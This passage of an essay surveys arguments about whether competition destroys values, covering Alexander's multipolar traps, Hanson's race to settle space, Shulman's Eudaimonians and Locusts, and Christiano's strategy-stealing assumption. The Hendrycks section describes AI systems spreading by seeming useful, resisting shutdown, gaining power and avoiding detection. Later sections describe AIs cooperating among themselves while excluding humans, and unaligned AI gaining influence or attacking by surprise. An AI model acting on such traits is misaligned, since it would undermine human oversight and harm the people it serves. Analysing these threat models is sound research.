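In one of Alexander's examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply to ten thousand, and food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time searching for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it starves. Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Whenever agents compete over one thing, any of them can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else. Once the others have done the same, no one has an advantage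 and all of them have lost what they sacrificed.

He applies this to real cases such as arms races, sweatshops and the spread of farming, and then asks why life is not much worse than it is. He finds four brakes:

- **Spare resources.** When there is more than enough, wasteful habits do not kill anyone.
- **Physical limits.** Exhausted workers produce less, and a woman can have only about one baby every nine months.
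- **Competition to please people.** A coffee grower has to offer wages that workers will accept and coffee that customers will buy.
- **Coordination.** Governments, customs and friendships can punish those who sacrifice a shared value.

Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Copying uses up spare resources and removes the limit on births, and a coffee grower with picking robots no longer has to satisfy any workers. He thinks technology might improve coordination, but not by enough. His remedy is a single power over everything, which he hopes will be an artificial superintelligence that shares human values.

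The examples support the claim that competition removes traits that slow growth, but not the claim that it eventually removes all of them. In the rat example, art only uses up resources, and food is so short that even a small loss is fatal, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. Real competition often stops well short of that. By Alexander's figures, large countries spend 5% to 30% of their budgets on defence, so military rivalry has not displaced all other spending. His forecast about technology is an extrapolation.

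Alexander also gives figures for how many people leave a religious group, the problem that makes the Hutterite example doubtful. The Quiverfull movement, a group of Christians who have as many children as possible, calculates that eight children per couple would take it from 2% of the population to half within three generations. But according to an article Alexander cites, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that holds for the movement, an average of only 1.6 of a couple's eight children stay, and the group shrinks unless it wins converts.

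Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish, not 100% selfish as Alexander seems to assume. This is a reasonable correction for people, since a little unselfishness can be enough to sustain a custom of punishing cheats. It works less well for selection over many generations, because even if most of Alexander's rats start out unselfish, the selfish ones eventually become the majority.

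### Hendrycks on artificial agents

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become the dominant force in AI development. By selfishness he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers then mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

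Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because different users want different things, and because groups of varied systems make better decisions than single ones. Each generation will resemble the previous one because developers adapt earlier models or reuse their designs and data. Some systems will spread faster than others because people copy what works. He says the traits that could help a system spread include being useful, merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will do slightly worse when breaking the law would be an advantage. Software generations can be so short that millions could pass within a human lifetime.

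There is a strong case that AI systems meet the three conditions, but the conditions are easy to meet. Dog breeds meet them too, and breeders still decide which dogs have puppies. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether people keep control over which AI systems spread. Hendrycks says that competition between companies and between countries will make people give up that control. He imagines a war in which commanders accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons because they see defeat as certain if they hold back. He also points out that developers abandoned programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for neural networks that perform better but that nobody fully understands. This shows that competition can make developers sacrifice a safety property, but not that selfish systems outsell honest ones. Customers have obvious reasons to avoid a product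 that deceives them, if they can detect the deception.

Hendrycks concedes part of this. He says that once the conditions hold, selection is certain and only its intensity is in question, and that the intensity depends on how fast systems adapt, how varied they are and how hard their owners compete. But the worked example shows that intensity can make the difference between two years and thirty thousand. He also argues that selection could be bad for the AIs themselves, since arms races might lock them into permanent conflict and make them suffer, if they can.

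### Millidge on what competition has built

Beren Millidge disagreed with much of this in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He considered a future with perhaps trillions of competing AIs, and asked whether Malthusian competition destroys everything except the drive to reproduce. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there are a great many species of them. If the pessimists were right, one supremely fit species should have replaced all the others.

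One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage depends on how common it is. As a successful species spreads, other species gain more by specialising in exploiting or resisting it, so its advantage shrinks. Suppose that, in the worked example, the faster type's advantage is one percentage point while it is rare, falls steadily as it spreads, and reaches zero when it holds 80% of all resources. The faster type then stops spreading at 80%, and the slower type keeps the other 20% indefinitely. Millidge adds that every organism has a limited energy budget, so none can be best at everything, and that each new species creates opportunities for others.

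Diversity does not guarantee welfare, and Millidge acknowledges that plankton presumably have no values. The mechanism protects whatever does well when rare. In a varied economy of artificial agents, each surviving type might be good at a different task without any of them enjoying anything.

He therefore relies more on a second argument, that competition produced human beings, including the values that pessimists expect it to destroy. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. Anger and envy motivate people to punish cheats and restrain anyone who becomes too powerful, and play is a way of exploring. Alexander credits art and love to periods of spare resources, but Millidge thinks that spare resources mostly lead to aimless drift. He argues that if a model implies that Malthusian competition eliminates creatures like us,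 the model must be wrong somewhere.

This is a serious objection to the claim that valued traits only hinder growth, and it is what one would expect if friendship helped our ancestors more than it burdened them. It shows that competition can produce such traits, but not that it usually does, since evolution also produced lions that kill cubs. In the online discussion of Millidge's talk, one commenter objected that no natural force, including competition and slack, systematically produces goodness. Someone defending the talk agreed that competition does so only in some circumstances, and added that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

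### Agents that merge, read minds and calculate

Millidge lists six conditions under which cooperative values evolve:

1. Many agents have roughly equal power.
2. Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
3. Agents need ways to prevent cheating and deception.
4. They remember past dealings, so reputation matters.
5. They can communicate well.
6. They cannot calculate the best move every time, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

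He doubts that advanced AIs would meet all of them, and three of their possible abilities cause particular trouble.

Empires have stayed limited in size partly because rulers depend on generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send out copies of itself instead, and it could merge with other minds. If joining the largest mind were better than staying outside, that mind would keep growing, and the condition of equal power would fail. Millidge hopes that a growing mind would have to adopt values that newcomers could accept, much as liberal societies attracted people with different beliefs. One commenter described a version of this bargain in which an agent with 1% of the bargaining power gets 1% of the say in what the merged mind wants, so an agent with no bargaining power would get no say.

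Agents that could inspect one another's thoughts would communicate and track reputations far better than people can, and cheating might become impossible. Cooperation would thrive, but anger at injustice and a sense of honour would lose their function, so many human values could disappear. Bostrom sees a way for some eudaemonic agents to benefit if scanning made promises verifiable and permanent. Rival coalitions in a war might then offer good terms to agents who had not yet chosen a side, and those who joined the winners could be permanently safe. But they would have to make the deal while the coalition still needed them.

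**Calculating every defection.** Game theory gives a simple test for when honesty pays. Suppose that two agents each earn 3 per round from honest dealing, that one of them can earn 5 once by cheating, and that both earn 1 per round after trust has broken down. If δ is the probability of another round, honesty pays when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

People who follow a rule against stealing may stay honest even when the chance of being caught is only 0.3, whereas an agent that calculated each case would steal. Millidge accepts that such calculating agents might still build something like a civilisation, but their good behaviour would not be a value in the philosopher's sense. A commenter distinguished friendship valued for its own sake from friendly behaviour that serves some other goal. People drop useful habits once they no longer need them, as children stop asking their parents for lifts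 once they can drive. Only friendship valued for its own sake would outlast its usefulness, and from then on it would reduce growth.

### Whether cooperation protects the weak

The same test shows why cooperation among equals need not extend to anyone else. Suppose one agent is so strong that it earns 4 per round by taking what it needs, compared with 3 from honest dealing. Honesty is then never the better choice, however many rounds remain. Hendrycks makes this point about humans and advanced AIs. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return, and AIs might similarly cooperate among themselves while ignoring humans.

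Other sources of altruism also leave some individuals out. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. Identical copies of an emulation would be perfectly related, so they could make great sacrifices for one another, but kinship would give them no reason to help strangers. Competition between groups rewards kindness within the group and hostility towards outsiders. Hendrycks mentions chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack others without mercy. A coalition can protect its weaker members from a bully only while its combined power exceeds the bully's, and it does not protect those it excludes.

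Intelligent agents might reason their way to caring about the weak. Hendrycks argues that this would protect humans only if moral truths exist, reasoning can find them, they favour humans, and the agents act on them. The last condition is the most doubtful under intense competition, because an agent that limits its own growth for moral reasons loses ground to one that doesn't.

One commenter on Millidge's talk observed that competition produced cooperation among humans of similar power, but that human treatment of other species is "not encouraging". Evolution gave humans affection, loyalty and a sense of fairness, yet people with these traits still run factory farms and buy from them.

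## The race to settle space

Selection needs a very long time to remove traits that slow growth only slightly, and no economy confined to one planet could grow fast for that long. Settling space might allow enough time. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so settlers could compete for unclaimed stars for far longer than recorded history. In his 1998 paper, Hanson worked out which settlers would end up at the front of such a race and considered what they would do to the cosmic commons, the resources of space that are open to whoever arrives first.

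Hanson wrote the paper mainly for people searching for extraterrestrial life. Some astronomers had argued that any civilisation able to cross between stars must have outgrown the urge to expand, while others assumed that life fills every niche. Hanson wanted to replace both intuitions with an economic model whose assumptions anyone could inspect. Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, but he was still citing it as a working paper in 2008.

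### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a craft that can land at an oasis and build a colony there. The colony grows on the oasis's resources, then uses what it has accumulated to launch new seeds. Many seeds never arrive, because they break down or hit dust on the way. Colonists decide how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and far the seeds fly, and how many resources to put into making each one hardier.

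Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists also have different values, which they pass on, and enough independence to act on them.

Under these conditions, the colonists who advance fastest reach the free oases first. Their descendants launch from further out and do the same, while slower colonists find the good oases already occupied. After enough generations, everyone at the front descends from colonists who moved outward at close to the highest sustainable speed. Those colonists need not have wanted to win, since any motive that produced the same behaviour would have had the same result.

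To say what "as fast as possible" means, let *x* be the distance a seed flies between oases, and *T* the time from one landing to the next, including the stay at the oasis. Let *G* be the number of seeds that one colony can expect to land in the next generation:

G = R/(CA)

Here *R* is what the colony has available to spend on seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds the colonists must launch for one to survive the flight. Colonists at the leading edge follow the strategy that solves this problem:

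maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

If *G* were below 1, the lineage would die out. If *G* were 2, each colony would found two more, so a colony could launch earlier, with only half the resources, and still replace itself. Its seeds would land before its neighbours', and its descendants would take the oases ahead first. Colonies with *G* = 2 would therefore lose the lead to colonies that launched sooner, and launches would keep getting earlier until *G* had fallen to exactly 1.

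On average, then, only one seed launched from a leading oasis founds another colony. The colony's economy may grow many thousandfold during its stay, but all that growth goes into seeds that never arrive.

### How fast the frontier moves

A simplified case with constant rates gives the speed of the frontier. Suppose that seeds fail at a rate *m* per light year, so colonists must launch e^(mx) of them for one to arrive. A colony grows at a rate *g*, so a stay of *s* years multiplies its resources by e^(gs). If it started with enough to make one seed, *G* reaches 1 when *gs* = *mx*, which means a stay of *mx*/*g* years. The flight takes another *x*/*v* years at speed *v*. Dividing the total time by the distance gives

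1/w = 1/v + m/g

where *w* is the speed of the frontier and both speeds are fractions of the speed of light, *c*. Hanson derives the same equation in general form, with *m* as the mortality rate at the end of the flight and *g* as the growth rate at the moment of launch.

| Seed speed | Losses per light year (m) | Growth per year (g) | Frontier speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.826c |
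| 0.9c | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.861c |
| 0.9c | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.861c |
| 0.9c | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.818c |
| 0.99c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.901c |
| 0.999c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.908c |

In the first row, a jump of 1,000 light years takes 1,111 years of flight and 100 years of growth. During those 100 years the colony's resources multiply about 22,000 times, enough to launch 22,000 seeds, of which one arrives. Doubling the growth rate speeds up the frontier exactly as much as halving the losses does. In the fourth row, colonists divert a tenth of their growth to something other than the race. They move less than 1% more slowly, but after 100,000 light years they are about 1,100 years late, which at the front means losing almost every oasis they might have wanted.

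Constant rates are a simplification. With them, *x* cancels out, so every length of jump gives the same frontier speed and there is no best time to leave. If each launch also used any fixed amount of resources, colonists could always do better by making fewer, longer jumps. Hanson's model has a definite optimum because oases are finite. A colony's growth eventually slows, and its seeds should leave only once that has begun. He adds that exactly constant mortality leads to an absurd result behind the frontier. If colonists care only about expected numbers, their seeds should always fly on rather than land in a crowded region, so none would ever land.

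Hanson also concludes that if the earliest colonists already behaved like those at the frontier, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow.

### What the race uses up

At the frontier, a seed that survives better can be worth far more than an ordinary one. If mortality per light year is constant, halving it reduces the number of launches needed per arrival to its square root. In Hanson's example, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth a million seeds that are twice as hardy, or a thousand that are twice as hardy again. Colonists would therefore spend up to a million times as much on each seed for the first improvement. The premium is smaller when losses are lower. With a loss rate of 0.01 per light year and a jump of 50 light years, one arrival takes fewer than two launches on average, and a seed that is twice as hardy is worth only 28% more.

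The race also leaves some oases empty. Colonists who fall behind the frontier find more and more oases occupied. If the best colony can launch only enough seeds for 1,000 to survive the flight, its lineage cannot last once each survivor's chance of finding a free oasis drops below one in a thousand. With these numbers, only a few oases would stay empty.

A bigger omission is resources that are slow to exploit. The speed equation sets a minimum growth rate that colonists will accept, because anyone who stays where growth is slower falls behind the wave. For a frontier at 0.826c and a loss rate of 0.01, the minimum is 4.7% a year even for seeds that fly at almost the speed of light, so colonists would ignore any resource that took more than about 15 years to double their wealth. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light, or mining its mass, could be too slow to be worthwhile. He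 compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the tree trunks largely untouched.

*Against the Empire* (2008) describes Hanson's scenario as a front of industrial activity spreading around a largely exhausted volume of space. That goes further than his 1998 model, in which the region behind the front is quiet and contains vast unused resources. Hanson suggests that a wave of alien colonists could have passed this way without our noticing. Surveys had found that nearby Sun-like stars lose less than 1% of their light to surrounding structures, as one would expect if the colonists took only the resources they could use quickly and then left. The model also predicts things that astronomers have not seen, such as a visible wall of fresh colonisation some distance away.

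A slower wave of settlers could use some of what the first wave had ignored. Hanson calls his neglect of such settlers perhaps the most serious gap in the paper. If a later wave left from the same place at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would at any given time have filled less than half the volume the first wave had, so ignoring it might be reasonable. A second wave faster than that would need its own analysis.

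Hanson never estimates what fraction of all resources the race would destroy. A colony that captured all the light from a star like the Sun for a century would have used about one part in a hundred million of what the star emits over ten billion years. The model is consistent with either a large or a tiny loss, depending on how quickly colonists can turn matter into seeds, although the paper's title suggests enormous waste.

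### The cost of a little more speed

One reason to expect great waste is that energy costs climb steeply near the speed of light. The kinetic energy of a seed, per unit of mass, is

c²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

The table gives this as a multiple of the seed's rest energy, the energy that converting its whole mass would release.

| Speed | Kinetic energy ÷ rest energy | Years to fly 1,000 light years |
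|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 1,111 |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 1,010 |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,001 |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 1,000.1 |

Travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes about 3.5 times as much energy and shortens a thousand-year trip by about nine years. If the first to land claims the whole star system, those nine years could decide who owns it.

But colonists could also use that energy to launch more seeds. If energy is the main limit on launches, a colony growing at 10% a year needs an extra 12.5 years to launch the same number at the higher speed. That wait is longer than the travel time saved on a jump of 1,000 light years, and the higher speed becomes worthwhile only beyond about 1,400. Seeds must also brake. Even a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, needs about three times as much starting mass to stop from 0.999c as from 0.99c. With braking included, launching at the higher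 speed takes 11 times as much energy, which lengthens the extra wait to 24 years and the break-even distance to more than 2,600 light years. At a loss rate of 0.01, jumps of that length would need hundreds of billions of launches for each arrival, so colonists in the worked example would choose a lower speed.

Real engines would make this worse. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, considered a 30-gram payload that could build a colony from local materials. To stop it from half the speed of light with a fusion rocket, the probe would have to weigh 20 kilograms before braking. Stopping from 80% of the speed of light would take 13.6 tonnes, and from 99% more than a billion tonnes. With an antimatter rocket, a 3.2-kilogram probe could stop from 99%.

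Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also describes limits on speed that more fuel cannot overcome. Near the speed of light, the thin gas between stars strikes a probe like a beam of high-energy protons. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, though a thin rod of the same length could go faster. Dust grains are also a danger. If all colonists reach roughly the same maximum speed, extra resources no longer help any of them arrive earlier.

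More broadly, he concludes that the race would not consume most of the universe. A civilisation that settles a modest region first can use its resources to launch fast probes at everything else. Doubling the width of that region gives it eight times as much matter. If one solar system contains enough resources to launch probes at 0.87c, as Sandberg argues, then giving them 100 million times as much energy would take at most 100 million solar systems, out of roughly 10^22 stars within reach. Probes made of ordinary matter are unlikely to survive the resulting speed, so the race should use far fewer solar systems than that.

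Sandberg names two cases in which the waste could return. One is a journey so dangerous that colonists must send enormous numbers of probes for even one to arrive. The other is a contest between rivals who have both reached the speed limit, so each can improve its odds of landing first only by sending more probes, which he compares to lottery tickets. He also warns that bad rules or early conflicts could cause great losses. If most of the value of resources lies in using them in the very distant future, as he argued in an earlier paper, spending them too soon could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

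His calculations also support Hanson's claim that stopping to gather resources can be faster than flying straight to a target. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies directly to a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A group with the other 20% would take 361 years to fly there directly. If it gathers resources from nearby stars first, it can launch faster probes and arrive in 214 years. It would need to spend between seven and 40 years gathering.

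### Life at the frontier and behind it

The 1998 model is about speed and waste, and none of its variables describes what a colonist feels. Colonists with *G* = 1 could be miserable, contented or unconscious. Ten years later, Hanson described the colonists' lives in more detail in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He imagined a wave of settlers a million years from now and estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants.

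In Hanson's account, a seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship, and could carry a single mind or the instructions for building trillions. "Rapacious" means that colonists at the frontier use up an oasis without caring what happens to it after their seeds leave. "Hardscrapple" means a tough life without luxuries, because the resources used for luxuries could have gone into faster growth or faster seeds. Hanson compares this life with those of most wild animals and most humans in history. Yet he says the colonists can still find value, nobility and happiness, since for them this is simply how things are. He gives no argument for that, though it is consistent with the selection effect.

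Most colonists fall behind sooner or later. Hanson expects those slightly behind to take large risks, because a gamble that usually fails might still return them to the front. They reach worse oases, which are more likely to be occupied already. To compensate, they stay longer, launch more and slower seeds, and put more resources into observation and fighting. Predators and parasites might live off the other colonists. Intense competition could also lead relatives along one path to cooperate by keeping outsiders away and avoiding each other's target oases.

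The region behind the front matters more for suffering, because it will eventually contain most of the settled volume. If every colonist cared only about the front, this region would contain wreckage, abandoned colonies and very few minds that could suffer. But Hanson points out that competition would select only weakly against a lineage that occasionally leaves a tiny fraction of its resources at an oasis far behind the front, where a few colonists give up the race and settle down. These colonists could then populate the surrounding oases and, in his view, easily defend them against later arrivals.

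The character of those regions would therefore depend on which colonists happened to leave settlers behind, and on what those settlers wanted. Hanson calls such behaviour "somewhat arbitrary", because the race does not favour any particular kind. A lineage might even race hard so that it could pursue other aims later. His model predicts much less about the places where nearly everyone would live than about the thin front of the wave.

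### Diversity, time and first arrival

Hanson's conclusions require colonists to vary enough for selection to favor some over others. In 2008 he said that one or two colonists determined to win above all else would be enough, given many generations. Without variety, the frontier moves at whatever speed the settlers choose. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) models a case in which every settled system has the same properties as the one that settled it, and all probes have the same maximum speed and range. The front advances through the combined motion of probes and stars, but no lineage can outcompete another because they are all alike. Hanson accepts that a stable central government could produce a similar result by making nearly all colonists share one personality, if it did so before enough colonists with different personalities had moved beyond the reach of threats and rewards.

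The race must also last for enough generations for selection to take effect. In the worked example, a lineage that moves 0.1% more slowly than its rivals is only 83 light years behind after 100,000 years, much less than one jump of 1,000 light years. Luck in landing would easily hide this gap. Crossing one galaxy could eliminate colonists who are much slower than the rest, but selection on small differences in spending would take millions of years or more.

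Armstrong and Sandberg describe a way of settling space that would leave almost no time for selection. A civilisation would launch probes directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy, using six hours of the Sun's energy output. Each probe would then build launchers and send more probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star. The values of the civilisation that sent the first probes would then matter far more than competition along the way.

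The two pictures differ mainly over how dangerous the journey is. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if a civilisation sends 40 probes to each galaxy at 0.99c, one should arrive even at the edge of the reachable universe. Their estimate of the dust implies that a probe has about a one in four billion chance of being destroyed in each light year, compared with one in a hundred in the worked example. At the lower risk, colonists would have little reason to stop, since every stop takes time. Dust is much denser inside galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg accept that probes may have to start from a few staging points outside our galaxy. Hanson assumed in 2008 that no seed can make a fast and reliable journey of a million light years. If he is wrong, the selection effect at the frontier would be much weaker.

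Finally, the race matters only if whoever lands first keeps the oasis. If settlers could agree on enforceable claims in advance, they could travel at whatever speed used the fewest resources and still receive their share. Technical progress would also weaken the pioneers' advantage, because a later and faster ship could overtake them. Hanson rules this out by assuming that technology has stopped improving. He also assumes that settlers gain little by developing neighbouring oases together, though he notes that on Earth such gains have recently let people far behind a frontier compete with those on it. If large, well-supplied followers could easily seize what small colonies had settled, the fastest lineages would lose most of the oases they reached, and selection would favour strength over speed.

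## Whether agents with better aims can copy the winning strategy

In Hanson's model of the race for space, the frontier goes to whoever moves fastest, whatever their motives. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued in 2012 that agents who care about welfare could therefore hurry too, and turn to welfare once the race was over.

### Racing first and living well later

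Shulman imagines two neighbouring advanced civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible and produce little welfare or even negative welfare. If the Locusts were bound to capture nearly everything, nobody could do much about it. If the two split the universe evenly and without waste, the outcome would be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

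Shulman expects something close to the even split. The Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed until their probes reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then use resources on welfare. Until then, the probes only need to carry instructions to produce welfare later. Each probe already needs an AI that can run a colony, along with star charts and technical records, and together these might take up exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The welfare instructions might add one part in a billion to that, and storage is a small part of a probe's mass. The instructions could even be a simple order to obey later messages.

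Shulman puts the resulting loss of speed at one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians fall 0.01 light years behind, or about four days of flight. Uneven gaps between stars and collisions with meteorites would make far more difference. A 1% loss of speed would put the Eudaimonians 100 million light years behind.

A simple model shows how much territory such delays would cost. Suppose that the two civilisations start a distance *d* apart, that the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction ε, and that whoever arrives first keeps a star. Take a star on the far side of the Eudaimonians' home, at a distance *r* from it. The Locusts have to travel *r* + *d* to get there, so the Eudaimonians arrive first if

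r < d(1 − ε)/ε

The stars that the Eudaimonians reach first fill a sphere about *d*/ε across. In the table, the civilisations start 10 light years apart and can travel 10 billion light years in any direction.

| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light years | Eudaimonian share of reachable space |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light years | About 50% |
| One in two billion | 5 light years | 31% |
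| One in a billion | 10 light years | 12.5% |
| One in 100 million | 100 light years | 0.01% |
| 1% | 100 million light years | Practically zero |

The Eudaimonians start to lose badly when their lag approaches the 10 light years that first separated the two civilisations. In a real race the lag would matter less exactly, because luck in landing or a century's head start could outweigh a lag of 100 light years. Neither would make up for a 1% penalty, which leaves the Eudaimonians with a bubble less than 1,000 light years across. Even if the Locusts had to go round settled space instead of flying through it, the bubble would stretch only about four million light years on its far side.

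Shulman's plan therefore works only if the Eudaimonians postpone almost everything they care about. In the earlier frontier example, colonists who diverted a tenth of their growth to other purposes moved nearly 1% more slowly. By this reckoning, those colonists would lose almost everything.

### Limited space, stable goals and burnt stars

Because the universe is expanding, galaxies recede faster the further away they are, and only those within several billion light years can be reached. This limits the distance over which selection can work. Without that limit, even Shulman's tiny penalty would be enough for the Eudaimonians to lose. After a trillion trillion light years, they would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

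Like Bostrom, Shulman points out that software can avoid copying errors. A probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any that differs from the rest. If each of three copies has a one in a billion chance of an error in a given bit, the chance that two copies have the same error is about three in a billion billion. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* extends this to whole minds. Early civilisations corrupted their knowledge as they passed it from one generation to the next, and even writing preserves rather little. With emulations, people could store a founder's entire mind and ask it about choices that the founder never faced.

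The race might still tempt both sides to burn resources for small gains in speed. Suppose that dismantling one star system gives a one in a trillion chance of securing a region of 10^15 systems. The expected gain is a thousand systems for the one dismantled, so a Eudaimonian has as much reason to do it as a Locust. Once only a million systems remain unclaimed, the same chance gives an expected gain of a millionth of a system. The Eudaimonians then stop burning resources and the Locusts continue, but by then extra speed can gain the Locusts very little.

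This protects the Eudaimonians' share of territory better than it protects the territory's value. If keeping up meant using up every system except those in the outermost 1% of the distance, only about 3% of the Eudaimonians' volume would be left to live in. Sandberg estimates that the race would use up only a minute fraction of the reachable stars, which suggests that the real loss would be tiny. Shulman's conclusion depends on that estimate as much as on the speed of the probes.

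### Replies to Shulman

Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could end up with a large share of the unburnt resources if they started with a large share of the frontier. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis only once it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He wrote that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

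Hanson's condition about the starting share matters because copying the fastest strategy preserves a share of the frontier without enlarging it. Colonists with good aims who start with 1% would finish with about 1%.

Another commenter doubted that anyone would build probes to create happiness for strangers, since the builders would gain nothing from it. Shulman's side of the discussion replied, reasonably, that launching the first probes would take a huge collective effort, and that people would be unlikely to support a swarm of pure replicators. Probes that offered their sponsors something, such as scientific information or protection from aliens, would attract more support.

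The same commenter worried that the Eudaimonians would have to use everything they won to defend it. Attacking across the distances between stars takes a lot of resources, but a lasting threat could still change how the Eudaimonians lived. They might want to save a star's energy for trillions of years, because computers can do more with the same energy when the universe is colder. If they feared losing the star, they could use the energy quickly and get less computation in total.

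### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, makes a similar claim about competition in general. He focuses on unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those people wanted it to have. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can later use it for any purpose, as with money or computing power.

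Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group acquires influence as well as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep about 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

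Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory. In some two-player games an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The proof shows that a good strategy exists but not what it is. The assumption is likewise about which strategies exist, and literally copying an AI's strategy may not be enough. For example, an AI's best plan might be a single surprise attack that humans could not survive. The human counterpart would be to attack the AI first, but humans would have to know it was there.

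One possible failure Christiano discusses is that people care about the present as well as the distant future, so they will spend resources that an AI would invest. He thinks this would give the AI only a one-time advantage, because people who care about the long term could keep investing as fast as the AI. If humans gave up half their 99% once, they would still hold 98% of what remained. A permanent handicap is much worse, because a gap of one percentage point a year in growth would eventually reverse the shares, as in the earlier 920-year example.

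Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, thought this reply was too quick. He argued that people might, after careful thought, wish they had given the long term much more weight, in which case even one early loss could waste much of the universe's potential. Christiano answered that he did worry about people neglecting the future. He added that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and that this failure probably belonged in his essay.

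Dai also argued that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its own goal with superhuman skill, and that people may not understand a clever strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant a general instruction to gain influence that the user could later use as they wished, while keeping the user in control, rather than a specific order such as "start a car company". People would then not need to invent the strategy themselves. They would still need to build an AI that they could trust with so general an instruction, which is the main unsolved problem.

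### Competitors who want the waste

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that writers, including Alexander, had not clearly separated two kinds of destructive competition. In one kind, negative-sum competition, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Two countries that build large arsenals out of fear of each other would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on other things. Racers who burn star systems to keep up with each other would all prefer to go more slowly. Since nobody wants the waste, a credible agreement could end it, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier.

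This remedy fails if one competitor wants the wasteful activity for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasts Locusts with a standard example in writing about AI, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If that machine is racing against people who want to fill the galaxies with happy lives, both sides have a reason to slow down, because both want galaxies left at the end. A Locust has no such reason. It wants to burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, so nobody can offer it a better outcome in which it burns less. If its rivals hold back in the hope that it will too, it only ends up with more.

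Some bargains may still be possible. War also slows a Locust down, so it might agree to a border and burn only the resources on its own side. The border would save the other side's territory but would not protect any minds the Locust created in its own.

The value of such a border depends on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance of this, and that ignoring Locusts altogether would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. If defenders had no such advantage, peaceful agents would need ever larger arsenals against opponents who enjoyed building weapons, and again no treaty could stop the build-up.

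Carlsmith concedes that the example is somewhat contrived, because he chose the one set of values that copying cannot match. Locusts would also have to come from somewhere. But he thinks agents gain a slight competitive advantage whenever they come to value power or growth for its own sake, so milder versions of locusts could appear without anyone intending to create them.

### What better aims might cost

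Carlsmith lists other disadvantages good agents might have. How much each matters depends largely on whether it causes a one-time loss or slows growth for as long as competition lasts.

Moral constraints are one example, since an agent that refuses to lie or steal may compete with others that do both. In empty space the refusal is no disadvantage, because there is nobody to rob. It is only a small disadvantage among traders who expect to deal with each other again, since cheats lose their partners. The disadvantage could be enormous if a single act settled the contest, such as a surprise attack on rivals who were still weak, because nobody would be left to punish the attacker. But bad agents may also have rules that hinder them, and Carlsmith accepted a questioner's point that moral constraints do not always favour the worse side.

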